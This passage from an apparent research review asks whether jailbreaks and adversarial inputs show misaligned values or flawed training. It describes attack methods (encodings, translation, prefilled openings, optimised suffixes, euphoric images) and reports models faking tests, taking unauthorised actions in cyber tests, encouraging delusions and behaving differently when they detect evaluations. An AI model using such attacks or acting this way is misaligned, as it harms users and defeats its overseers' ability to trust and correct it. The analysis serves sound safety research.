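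Such an agent wouldn't need a nonsense suffix, because it might split a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts, or reword a request to another copy of itself until the copy agreed. Whether it would want to do so depends on how its refusals relate to its values. If refusing harmful requests is one of the agent's own values, Turner's argument implies that it will protect its refusals, just as honest people don't look for arguments that would persuade them to steal. If refusal is a barrier between the agent and what it wants, the same ability to reflect will help it find a way round, much as employees who think the expenses policy is stupid look for loopholes in it.

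Some evidence suggests that models bend rules when they are blocked. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly told the open model Gemma 3 27B that its answers were wrong, which raised the rate at which it looked at an answer key by 38 percentage points. Looking at an answer key is very different from attacking one's own safety training, and the team attributes the change to a state resembling frustration, not to a plan. But Pope's point depends on the model having little to gain, which is less true of an agent with a long task than of a chatbot answering a question.

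### The noise that models preferred to a cure for cancer

Case D comes closest to showing where a hard search of a model's own evaluation would lead. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues studied "functional wellbeing", their term for behaviour that would indicate doing well or badly in a being whose welfare clearly matters. They did not claim that models are conscious.

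The team placed pairs of conversations in a model's context, written as though the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". From many such answers they estimated a utility for each experience, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. In models of this type, the probability of choosing A over B is

Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal means give 50%, and a gap as large as the denominator gives about 84%. The team also asked models to rate their happiness from 1 to 7 and gave them a way to end conversations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, jailbreak attempts scored lowest of the common kinds of conversation, at −1.63, below conversations with users in crisis, at −1.34. This fits Pope's impression that chatbots prefer not to be jailbroken, though safety training could have produced the answer directly.

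They then searched for the inputs that models liked best, which they called euphorics. For images, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent so that the model would prefer the image in forced choices. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, the image for Qwen 2.5 VL 72B began with a score of about −2, passed the best ordinary picture after about 75 steps, and levelled off near +4.5 within 500. It still looked like static to a person, but models described such images as kittens, baby pandas, smiling families or a blue-skinned Buddha in a garden.

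The team had models rank 30 images together with 644 written descriptions. The euphoric images ranked above 97% to 100% of the descriptions, including ones in which cancer is cured or world hunger ends. Reversing the search produced "dysphoric" images, which ranked below 99% of the descriptions, including one of an asteroid destroying the Earth. Models described these images as showing bloody or distorted faces, worms and ants. The Center for AI Safety advised against scaling up research on such images, in case models have experiences that matter morally.

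The search had rewarded only the forced choices, but other measures also changed. With euphorics, the average self-rating rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, answers to open questions became more cheerful, and models became less likely to end a conversation. A model shown dysphoric images summed up the future in one word, "grim". Euphorics hardly changed scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, so the images had not simply confused the models.

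In the experiment most relevant to this question, a model repeatedly chose among four options without knowing in advance what each would show it. One led to euphoric images, one to pleasant ordinary pictures, one to unpleasant ordinary pictures and one to dysphoric images. The model had to try every option once and could then choose freely. Random choice would have led to euphoric images in 25% of the 100 rounds. Qwen 2.5 VL 32B chose them in 61% of rounds, Qwen 3 VL 32B in 78% and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B in 82%.

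The Center describes this as drug-seeking. The models returned to an adversarial input after someone else had made it and put it within reach, much as customers return to foods that companies have designed. The models didn't look for such an input themselves, and the gradient search that produced the images used information about the network that a model normally can't access while answering.

The result also depended on what the search could change. The team trained other models to write euphoric text, and one result described fairly ordinary pleasures: sunlight through leaves, fresh bread, children's laughter and a loved one's hand. Models still preferred such text to curing cancer and, in contrived settings, to saving a human life. When the search could adjust every pixel of an image, it produced static. The image's strangeness therefore reflects the freedom and power of the search as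 well as anything the model values.

### Strange preferences or a fooled report

A model that ranks static above a cure for cancer may have a very strange preference, or it may have an ordinary preference and misperceive the image. If it perceives the static as kittens and smiling families, then its preference is for those things, and the image has fooled its vision in the same way that a sticker can make a shoe look like a cup. The image may instead have corrupted the comparison itself, so that the model names the image as its choice regardless of how it interprets the content.

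The effects on other measures count mainly against the last explanation, that the image only made the model more likely to pick it in a forced choice. If that were so, the model's self-ratings and the mood of its writing should have stayed about the same. Ren told Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, that the team optimizes only for which of two options the model prefers, and that the wider effects suggest wellbeing is a robust concept. Jhaveri and colleagues similarly propose testing for such states by checking whether several measures agree and whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it.

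But these measures were never fully separate: across 42 models, self-ratings and forced choices had an average correlation of 0.47 even without optimized images. An image that made positive language more likely in general could raise the ratings, make the model's writing more cheerful and lead the model to choose that image in comparisons, even if the model didn't evaluate it as better than the alternatives. Agreement among the measures shows that the image affects something they share, which could be just a general tendency towards positive language.

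The four-option test is harder to explain this way, because cheerfulness alone doesn't identify which option leads to the static. The model had to connect its choices with their results and act on that connection. But if the earlier images remain in the model's context, they could still distort every later choice directly. Researchers could rule this out by replacing the images with a written record of what the model had seen. If the model still went back to the euphoric option, its preference would not depend on the static being in view.

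The models' descriptions of the images support the bad-eyesight explanation, though the attack may have influenced the descriptions too. That explanation also has to account for why the static scored higher than the best ordinary picture. Perhaps the search packed more apparent kittens and smiles into one image than any photograph contains.

Euphoric images made for one model have little or no effect on others. A preference that models share, such as a liking for kittens, can't explain why a particular patch of static works on only one of them, so the images must exploit something peculiar to each network. They resemble Nakkiran's non-transferring examples, from which a new classifier learned almost nothing. A single network could have a strange preference that no other shares, but a flaw in how it sees or scores images seems more likely.

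How much a model will give up for the images is also informative. Someone who truly preferred an experience to the end of world hunger should be willing to do a great deal to get it. The team offered euphoric images as a reward for answering unsafe requests, and compliance usually rose by less than 5 percentage points. Safety training may have outweighed the preference. Even so, the effect is small for images that the model ranked above a cure for cancer when it was comparing an image with a sentence and nothing depended on its answer.

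### Feelings, preferences and role-play

Other critics question whether such measures track feelings at all. In *Do bots feel bad?* (October 2026), the philosopher Iwan Williams examined three studies of this kind, including the Center's. Williams accepts that they found fairly systematic patterns and internal states that go with them, but states that feel pleasant or unpleasant are only one explanation. The model could have a preference without feeling pleasure, or could judge that something is good, as a bored chess player can judge that a position is winning. It could also be playing a character who has feelings. Asking a model which experience made it happier presupposes that it can be happy, which may lead it to answer as if it can.

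Williams finds the option to end conversations more convincing than the self-reports, because animals normally try to stop whatever causes them pain or displeasure. However, the link between low utility and ending the conversation was much stronger in some models than in others. A model that had learned which topics are inappropriate might also end conversations about them and report that they made it sad. The team could predict utilities from the internal activity of 12 open models, but did not alter that activity to see whether the models would end conversations more often.

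Williams also objects that there was no matching experiment for pleasant states, one in which a model could act to get more of something. The four-option test partly fills that gap, but only for optimized images, not for the ordinary conversations that most of the study was about.

These doubts matter less for the question of values than for that of feelings, because a preference that steers a model's choices can count as a value even if the model feels no pleasure. Role-play is a more serious problem. The philosopher Jeff Sebo told Gioino that it remains unclear whether a system is expressing actual feelings or representing what a helpful assistant would feel. In the second case, the liking for static belongs at most to the Assistant persona, and a different persona might not share it.

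Gilg and colleagues provide better evidence that an inner score can drive choices. They changed which task Gemma chose by pushing its activity along one direction. But Williams points out that removing that direction left the model's natural choices almost unchanged, so it can be only part of what produces them, and that the same steering had no effect in a larger Qwen model. An image that raised such a score might therefore influence behaviour less than one would expect from the score.

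A fairer test of whether a model would seek such inputs would require it to give up more than the chance to look at other pictures, which was all it gave up in the four-option test. Researchers could give the model a task it normally works hard at, let it interrupt the work to see a euphoric image, and explain beforehand that the image is static built to fool it. On Turner's account, a reflective model that cares about the task should leave the image alone. If the model kept going back to the image while its work was unfinished, it would be much harder to argue that it had merely mistaken the static for a picture of kittens.

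## What repeated failures say about the training method

Adversarial failures have appeared in many models over many years. They could show that a particular model has bad values, or that training methods don't reliably produce the values developers intend. A failure that nearly every model shares is weak evidence that any one of them has bad values, but it may be much stronger evidence against the training method, because the method is one of the things those models have in common.

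Suppose a reliable training method produces models that withstand a determined attacker 50% of the time, and an unreliable method produces models that withstand one 5% of the time. One broken model favours the view that the method is unreliable by a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Ten broken models from ten developers favour it by 1.9¹⁰, or about 600. This treats the models as independent, which is more reasonable than treating 100 suffixes for one model as independent. But the ten models share a basic design and much of their pretraining text, and either could have caused the failures instead. If an attack would break any neural network regardless of how it was trained, the ratio falls to 1. Nonsense inputs may be such attacks, because they also defeat image classifiers, which have no safety training.

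The UK AI Security Institute has found failures in every system it has tested, but models are improving. According to Computer Weekly, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

### A simple rule that fails to generalise

One participant in an online debate used this record to dispute the optimistic view that capable models should learn human values easily. Optimists hold this view because current models already reason well about morality and human values are everywhere in their training data. The participant replied that a rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm should then be one of the easiest to instil, because it is simple and common in the data, and skilled researchers have spent years reinforcing it. To avoid arguments about borderline cases, the participant considered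 only blatant requests, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or help hacking a hospital.

Models have still granted such requests when users translated them into Zulu, put them in the past tense or placed them inside a data file. Anyone who understood the rule would see that a recipe for sarin is just as dangerous in Zulu. Developers block each trick, and attackers soon find another. The participant concluded that these failures were a form of goal misgeneralization, in which models had learned narrow substitutes for the rule that produce the right refusals on training examples but fail elsewhere.

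One could call this a lack of robustness rather than a matter of values. The participant answered that models seem to know the rule even as they break it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers some support for this. Its experiments inserted the markers that normally introduce an assistant's reply into the middle of harmful answers. The model's activity at these markers distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answers went on, and much more clearly than its activity at the last word it had written. The model therefore seems to have information about the harm but may make little use of it while continuing an answer. That is closer to the pharmacist who fails to think of a drug interaction than to someone who knowingly does wrong.

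Others in the debate objected that someone can be fooled without lacking morals, like the nurse misled by swapped labels. The reply was that jailbreaks don't generally work by giving models false beliefs, and that we would call a person unethical if talk alone persuaded them to commit a murder they knew was wrong. Another participant pointed out that many readable jailbreaks do tell the model a false story in which helping would be right, which would be useless against a system that had learned no morality.

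This argument is a good defence of the model's values when a jailbreak relies on a false story. It doesn't apply to the Zulu example, because translating a request adds no false story. It also doesn't show that the training method worked, since developers wanted a model that would refuse even when someone lied to it.

The argument against the method depends on how hard developers have tried. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged, which suggests the developer had not tried very hard to stop it.

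### Which edge cases can tell two AIs apart

Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader argument in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another online supplement to their book. They compare an AI that deeply wants to help with one whose stranger drives usually coincide with helpfulness, but which would prefer some other situation. Both would help people in ordinary use, so we can distinguish them only in edge cases. Similarly, our ancestors' behaviour passed on their genes fairly well, and only the invention of birth control showed that people were pursuing other things.

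The edge cases include both jailbreaks and failures that needed no jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks by faking tests, and one user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again. Chatbots have encouraged users' delusions, although the same models readily say that doing so is harmful.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that good behaviour in ordinary use can't distinguish the two AIs. But an edge case can distinguish them only if they would behave differently in it. A search for nonsense text that causes failure might well succeed against the AI that deeply wants to help, just as a search found text that made Llama print an arbitrary 19-digit number. The delusions are better evidence, because no attacker was looking for a failure and an AI that cared about its users would have had a reason to stop.

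Even this evidence is ambiguous. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that ChatGPT may in some sense forget what it knows about psychosis hours into a conversation. Alternatively, it may be pursuing a particular kind of user satisfaction. Researchers could test for forgetting by showing the chatbot its own advice about delusions partway through such a conversation. If it still encouraged the delusion, forgetting would be a poor explanation.

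### Misuse and what the developer wanted

An online post from 2023 argued that getting a chatbot to explain bomb-making is misuse and doesn't show that the model is misaligned. Users engineer these failures to get what they want, whereas a misaligned model would pursue something unintended on its own. We don't expect kitchenware to refuse every use its maker would dislike, and people don't meet that standard either, since con artists, politicians and salespeople regularly trick them into acting against their values. Even if a grandmother can be tricked, the author would call her aligned in the sense that matters most for human survival. The author also suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid embarrassing output in normal use, in which case jailbreaks would be weak evidence of what the company could achieve if it tried harder.

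One reader replied that a model can be aligned with a user who wants a bomb and misaligned with the company that trained it to refuse. Another thought chatbots should meet the standards of computer security, because attackers can be anonymous and thorough. A chatbot might believe that it is in a video game where it has to hit its neighbour, which a person is unlikely to believe. Readers agreed more about Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had aggressively gaslit some users without anyone crafting an input to make it do so. Neither Microsoft nor the users seemed to want this behaviour.

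The grandmother comparison and the developer's complaint are compatible. Suppose a company trains its staff never to give out passwords, and most of them still give one out when a caller sounds upset. The company should conclude that its training doesn't work, but it has learned very little about whether its staff are honest.

Attacks that use nonsense text weaken both sides of this debate. The misuse argument compares models with people who fall for a con, but people aren't conned by strings of unrelated tokens. The inner-misalignment argument relies on tricks that show what the model failed to learn. For example, if a model refuses a request in English but complies in Zulu, its rule was partly about English. A nonsense suffix doesn't identify a gap of this kind, and the search that finds such suffixes can also force outputs unrelated to any moral rule.

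The developer's complaint still applies, because the developer wanted the model to refuse the request with or without a suffix. To tell whether the fault lies in safety training or in neural networks in general, we need to know how the suffix gets past the training.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks, one of which it calls competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. For example, the attacker can tell the model to begin its reply with enthusiastic agreement. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely comes after such an opening. This worked on GPT-4 for 22% of 32 harmful requests, compared with 6% when the required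 opening was only "Hello!"

The other cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. GPT-4 could read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. It gave harmful replies to 34% of the requests when they were written in Base64 and asked for an encoded answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't understand the encoded text, so the attack almost never worked on it.

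Combining such techniques raised success on GPT-4 to 94%. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude v1.3. Claude resisted all the role-play attacks, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, but this didn't protect it from the other attacks.

Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve either problem. A larger model understands more kinds of text, so safety training has more to cover. Competing objectives are part of the training itself. The method behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, maximises roughly

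average reward − β × (distance from the pretrained model) + γ × (skill at predicting pretraining text),

where human preferences determine the reward, and β and γ set the weight of the other two terms. Training therefore trades good behaviour against remaining a good predictor of text, whatever the size of the model.

Competing objectives explain much of case A, because the suffix gets the model to start by agreeing, and training in text prediction favours continuing from that start. Mismatched generalization fits less well, because the harmful request is still in plain English. Unfamiliar text also isn't enough by itself to explain the failure, since Arditi and colleagues found that activity along the refusal direction stayed high with a random suffix.

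### Refusals only a few tokens deep

A reply's opening matters so much because safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed that a few opening words can make a model look safe. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. Making its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate to 2.1%. The safety-trained version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

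The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is

*P*(*h* | *x*) = *P*(*h*₁ | *x*) × *P*(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁),

where *h*₁ is the answer's first token. Training can bring the whole product close to zero by making *h*₁ very unlikely, while the rest stays as likely as before once *h*₁ is there. Little in ordinary training corrects this. Human writers don't normally produce examples in which an assistant starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening that could be penalised.

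To see whether real models had taken this shortcut, the team gave them harmful answers and measured, at each position *k*,

*D*ₖ = KL(*P*_trained(· | *x*, *h*₁…*h*ₖ₋₁) ‖ *P*_pretrained(· | *x*, *h*₁…*h*ₖ₋₁)).

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is 0 when they are identical. In both Llama and Gemma, safety training changed the predictions for the first few tokens far more than those for later ones.

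The team then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover after starting a harmful answer. They used 256 harmful requests, paired with answers that often began with up to 100 harmful tokens before switching to a refusal. They mixed in harmless instructions to keep the model useful. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the first 5 tokens of the reply | 42.1% | 2.8% |
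| Attacker writes the first 40 tokens of the reply | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Shallow training therefore seems to explain a large part of why suffixes worked on this model, which makes case A evidence about the training method after all. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the new training stopped almost all attacks that wrote the opening directly, while nearly a fifth of suffix attacks still succeeded.

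The result also makes bad values a less plausible explanation, because 256 examples of an abrupt refusal are unlikely to have given Llama a concern for victims that it previously lacked. But six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the original model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Someone who thinks values must be fairly stable could conclude that Llama had no real values about such requests, good or bad.

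Shallow refusals remain a problem in 2026. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* describes an attack that writes the opening of the model's answer for it. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) tested standard safety training on small models and found that this technique raised the average attack success rate by 59 percentage points on Gemma2-2B, to 65%, and by 40 points on Llama3.1-8B, to 43%.

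Newer methods help some models much more than others. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cut the average success rate of such attacks across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, and to 5.5% or less on three of them. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps safety training concentrated near the start of the reply, but replaces the opening refusal with a written assessment of the request and a decision that governs the rest. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes shallow refusals to models' tendency to stay consistent with the text so far, and warns that this tendency can cause failures even after a refusal has begun.

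### Dispositions without deliberation

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière argues that training is shallow in a more important way, because it gives models dispositions to respond to certain prompts in certain ways but no ability to reason about what to do when norms conflict. Suppose a student asks for help with a practice debate that requires the chatbot to argue for something hateful. Refusing would be unhelpful, but agreeing would be harmful. According to Millière, current models don't weigh these considerations, and the wording of the prompt determines which disposition the model acts on.

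People face such conflicts too. In an example Millière takes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, someone can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise. That person has a reason to keep the promise and a stronger reason to break it, and can weigh the two to decide what to do. Likewise, when someone claiming to be a colleague urgently asks an employee for access to a system, the employee can stop to ask what might go wrong and whether there is a safer way to help. People often fail to do this when they are rushed, stressed or overworked, and con artists take advantage of that. But people can learn to do it better, and Millière notes that officials who handle highly sensitive secrets are remarkably hard to trick.

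This explains readable jailbreaks better than it explains nonsense suffixes. Such a suffix gives the model no competing obligation to weigh, and a person could ignore it without moral reasoning. Millière accepts that some attacks don't exploit conflicts between norms, and says that a classifier can easily detect meaningless token sequences. That may be too optimistic about classifiers in general, since Zhu and colleagues report that Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the strongest known attack on deployed classifiers, evades them almost perfectly.

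Still, deliberation might help indirectly against nonsense suffixes. A model that reasons before it replies has time to detect that the request is harmful, and the suffix has to keep working throughout that reasoning. In Millière's tests, however, DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, sometimes mentioned safety concerns in its reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway. In another test, it wrote out a recipe for napalm in its reasoning and then refused in its final answer. OpenAI trained o1 to reason about the company's safety policies. Millière considers this approach promising, but o1 still failed against 28% of attacks on one standard test.

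### Whether longer reasoning lowers attack success

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering. In one set of tests, the models had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker used that text to try to make them give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. With enough reasoning, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, although the team had not trained the models against them.

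One of these attacks closely resembled a nonsense suffix. Like Fort, the team optimised embeddings directly instead of choosing real tokens. Longer reasoning helped against this attack in almost all the tasks, though enough optimised embeddings still defeated the longest reasoning tested. This is good evidence that reasoning can weaken the effect of a meaningless optimised input. But the models were doing mathematics under a clear instruction, which is much simpler than deciding whether to help someone.

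For harmful requests, longer reasoning made the models more robust against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks but gave little protection against an AI attacker that could keep rewriting the request. The team attributed this to ambiguity in what counts as harmful. The attacker would remove the signs of bad intent until answering no longer clearly broke the rules. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview at its lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at its highest, with little difference among the three levels in between.

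Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 open models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 tokens to 16,000, the share of instructions planted in its material that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Longer reasoning brought no clear gain on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length.

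Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to write something harmful, which matters if the attacker can read the reasoning. If each token has a one in ten thousand chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

Reasoning may also fail because the attack interferes with it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps only if a model can still follow instructions when given the altered input. In tests with images optimised by gradient search, adding an instruction to disregard text in the image made the most robust model much harder to attack but the least robust one easier to attack. A nonsense suffix could also leave a model unable to use its extra reasoning well, although the paper did not test suffixes.

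Studies of reasoning models support this concern. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that in models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, the first sentence of the reasoning can completely determine whether they refuse. The weak point has moved from the start of the answer to the start of the reasoning. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, pushed one such model's internal activity away from refusal. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original reasoning, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning during the push. The original reasoning had therefore made refusals harder to reverse. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, also found that very long reasoning about harmless puzzles can weaken refusal.

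There is less evidence about real suffixes. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Zou and colleagues' search method still succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that reasons before it answers. The model was more robust than smaller ones, but it is unclear how much of this came from its reasoning. The same experiments showed that judging an attack by the reply's opening words overstates its success, so some models that appear to have complied may only have begun to agree.

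## How to report such failures in an alignment assessment

Developers publish two main kinds of safety document about new models. In a system card, they describe the tests they ran before release, and in a risk report, they argue that the remaining danger is acceptable. In both, they have to decide whether a working adversarial suffix is evidence about misuse by attackers or about alignment, meaning whether the model pursues what its developers intended.

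### Where Anthropic puts jailbreaks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports adversarial failures in several chapters. It covers attempts to get past the cybersecurity filters under cyber safeguards, harmful requests under harmlessness, and prompt injection under agent safety. A separate alignment assessment covers behavior such as misleading users and evading restrictions. The November card for version 5.2 keeps these divisions, according to the outline in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

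The alignment chapter also covers cooperation with misuse, so the categories overlap. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it listed "cooperation with misuse of the model by a user" alongside deception as misaligned behaviour. Anthropic therefore treats a model's agreement to a plainly worded request for help with a crime as evidence about alignment, but it is a failure of safeguards if an attacker gets the same help by defeating a filter. A nonsense suffix that overcomes the model's own refusals could reasonably go under either heading.

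Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) defines misalignment as a "latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The computation must be able to influence the output, and it must be one that a reasonable person with full understanding would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the document that describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

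Under this definition, the tutorial in case A doesn't by itself prove misalignment, because the verdict depends on how the model came to write it. If the suffix kept the harmfulness of the request from affecting the model's decision, a reasonable person might see only a mistake, and Mowshowitz reads the definition as excluding honest mistakes. If the model took into account that someone would be hurt and helped anyway, the same person would object. The definition allows for interpretability tools that may not exist yet, so it can't settle many real cases.

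The report also distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which shows up across a broad range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only under conditions so narrow that training and testing could miss them. Misalignment can also emerge naturally or be engineered by a person or an AI. Case C is context-dependent and engineered. Anthropic thinks severe pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about is very unlikely, but it is less confident about the context-dependent kind. Mowshowitz objects that the narrow condition could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, which would make context-dependent misalignment at least as dangerous as the pervasive kind.

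### What developers and reviewers count as evidence

The failures that Anthropic has recently examined most closely as alignment problems occurred without adversarial input. In an outside partner's tests of hacking ability, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

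Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to an operational security failure and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The testers supplied the task, but the model chose harmful means. Reports on adversarial failures could likewise distinguish what the testers supplied from what the model chose.

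*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also reports how extensively Anthropic searched for such incidents. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three, and a fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else as serious. These details help readers judge how strong the evidence is that no other incident this serious occurred.

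OpenAI uses fixed tests, monitors models during training and internal use, and has auditing agents look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, so they may give the answers evaluators expect.

METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the same concern about Anthropic's tests. In March it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. But it doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised the tests and because the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR was more confident that the risk was low because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

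METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more critical. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They relied only on Anthropic's own document.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved and that developers can't yet guarantee how their systems will behave. In 96% of cases in an AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

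Nonsense inputs may make this problem worse, because hardly anyone except a tester or an attacker would type one. A model might comply or refuse because it thinks the exchange is a test, and the result would then be weak evidence of how it behaves when it believes the consequences are real.

### The false-alarm problem

Some alignment researchers want a method for finding a situation in which a model that is behaving well would behave badly, which they call a bad context. For example, a model might write safe code during testing but insert a security flaw once it was in use. The task is simple to describe, since it involves finding a string that makes the model do something bad and reading the output to confirm it. But nobody has a reliable way to do this for strong models, and researchers expect they would need to examine the model's internal activity.

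A suffix search can find a string that jailbreaks almost any model whose weights are available, so finding one is weak evidence about the model's values. Suppose 5 out of 100 models have a bad value, and a search jailbreaks 99% of those and 95% of the others. If an assessor rejects every model that the search jailbreaks, they will reject about 95, of which about 90 have good values. If they instead excuse every jailbreak, they will accept all five bad models when jailbreaks are the only evidence against them.

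The obvious remedy is to look for bad contexts that aren't jailbreaks, but researchers haven't agreed on what counts as one. One proposal is to judge by whether the bad behaviour continues. On this view, a single bad token matters little, but a model is dangerous if it keeps taking bad actions without recovering, as it would while carrying out a plan to take power. A critic pointed out that a strong jailbreak could also push a well-meaning model into a long run of bad behaviour, and wanted the definition to include how likely the model would be to encounter such an input without an attacker.

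Another participant suggested restricting the search to plausible text, as measured by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. This would exclude most nonsense suffixes, but also the random trigger in case C. Plausible text doesn't guarantee a natural failure either. A search through paraphrases of a harmless prompt might find an ordinary-looking one that makes the model misbehave. That would be a real jailbreak, but weak evidence of bad intentions if the search had to try millions of paraphrases to find it.

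Evaluators might also be able to ask a model directly what would make it misbehave. But a model that has learned to go from A to B often can't go from B to A, so it could respond to a trigger without being able to name it.

### What a report should record

Since nobody can yet separate jailbreaks from other bad contexts by definition, a report should include enough detail for readers to judge each failure. Seven items seem most useful:

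1. **The input and how someone found it.** This includes the starting text, the score that the search optimised, and whether the string appears in the training data. A match in the training data would count against an accidental weakness and suggest a trained trigger. Developers can keep the string itself private.
2. **The search effort.** Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe an attacker's capability by knowledge of the system, limits on the allowed changes, and computing effort. Recording these, along with failed searches, keeps readers from mistaking a very rare failure for a typical one.
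3. **Who supplied the harmful aim.** If the user's request or the search target contained it, the output can't show that the aim was the model's own.
4. **Competence and persistence.** The four behavioural tests described earlier can rule out merely erratic output. They can also show whether the model keeps pursuing an aim after the user has dropped it.
5. **Internal evidence.** Researchers can compare signals for harm, refusal and persona with no suffix, a random suffix and a working one. The random suffix rules out changes that any added clutter would cause.
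6. **Behaviour on nearby natural inputs.** Good behaviour on ordinary versions of the request counts against an open willingness to do harm, though not against a hidden one. If the model fails on those too, the nonsense isn't needed to explain the failure.
7. **A control search for harmless odd behaviour.** If harmless oddities are just as easy to produce, the success of the attack doesn't show a special readiness to do harm.

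A search that finds no failures does not show that the model has none. Schwinn and colleagues explain that an attack gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can fail, and that an upper bound requires a mathematical guarantee. They recommend checking that attacks improve with more computing power. If the attacks don't improve, the search may be faulty.

The report should also establish that the developers wanted the model to refuse. Schwinn and colleagues point out that some robustness tests count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, even though some models have no rule against it. Such a test measures differences in design as well as resistance to attack. They also warned in 2025 that AI judges were often only slightly more accurate than guessing, so people should check a sample of their verdicts.

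*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a useful standard for internal evidence from Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence for a given internal state from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the state is absent. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the state isn't connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more requires a connection to a concrete choice or action.

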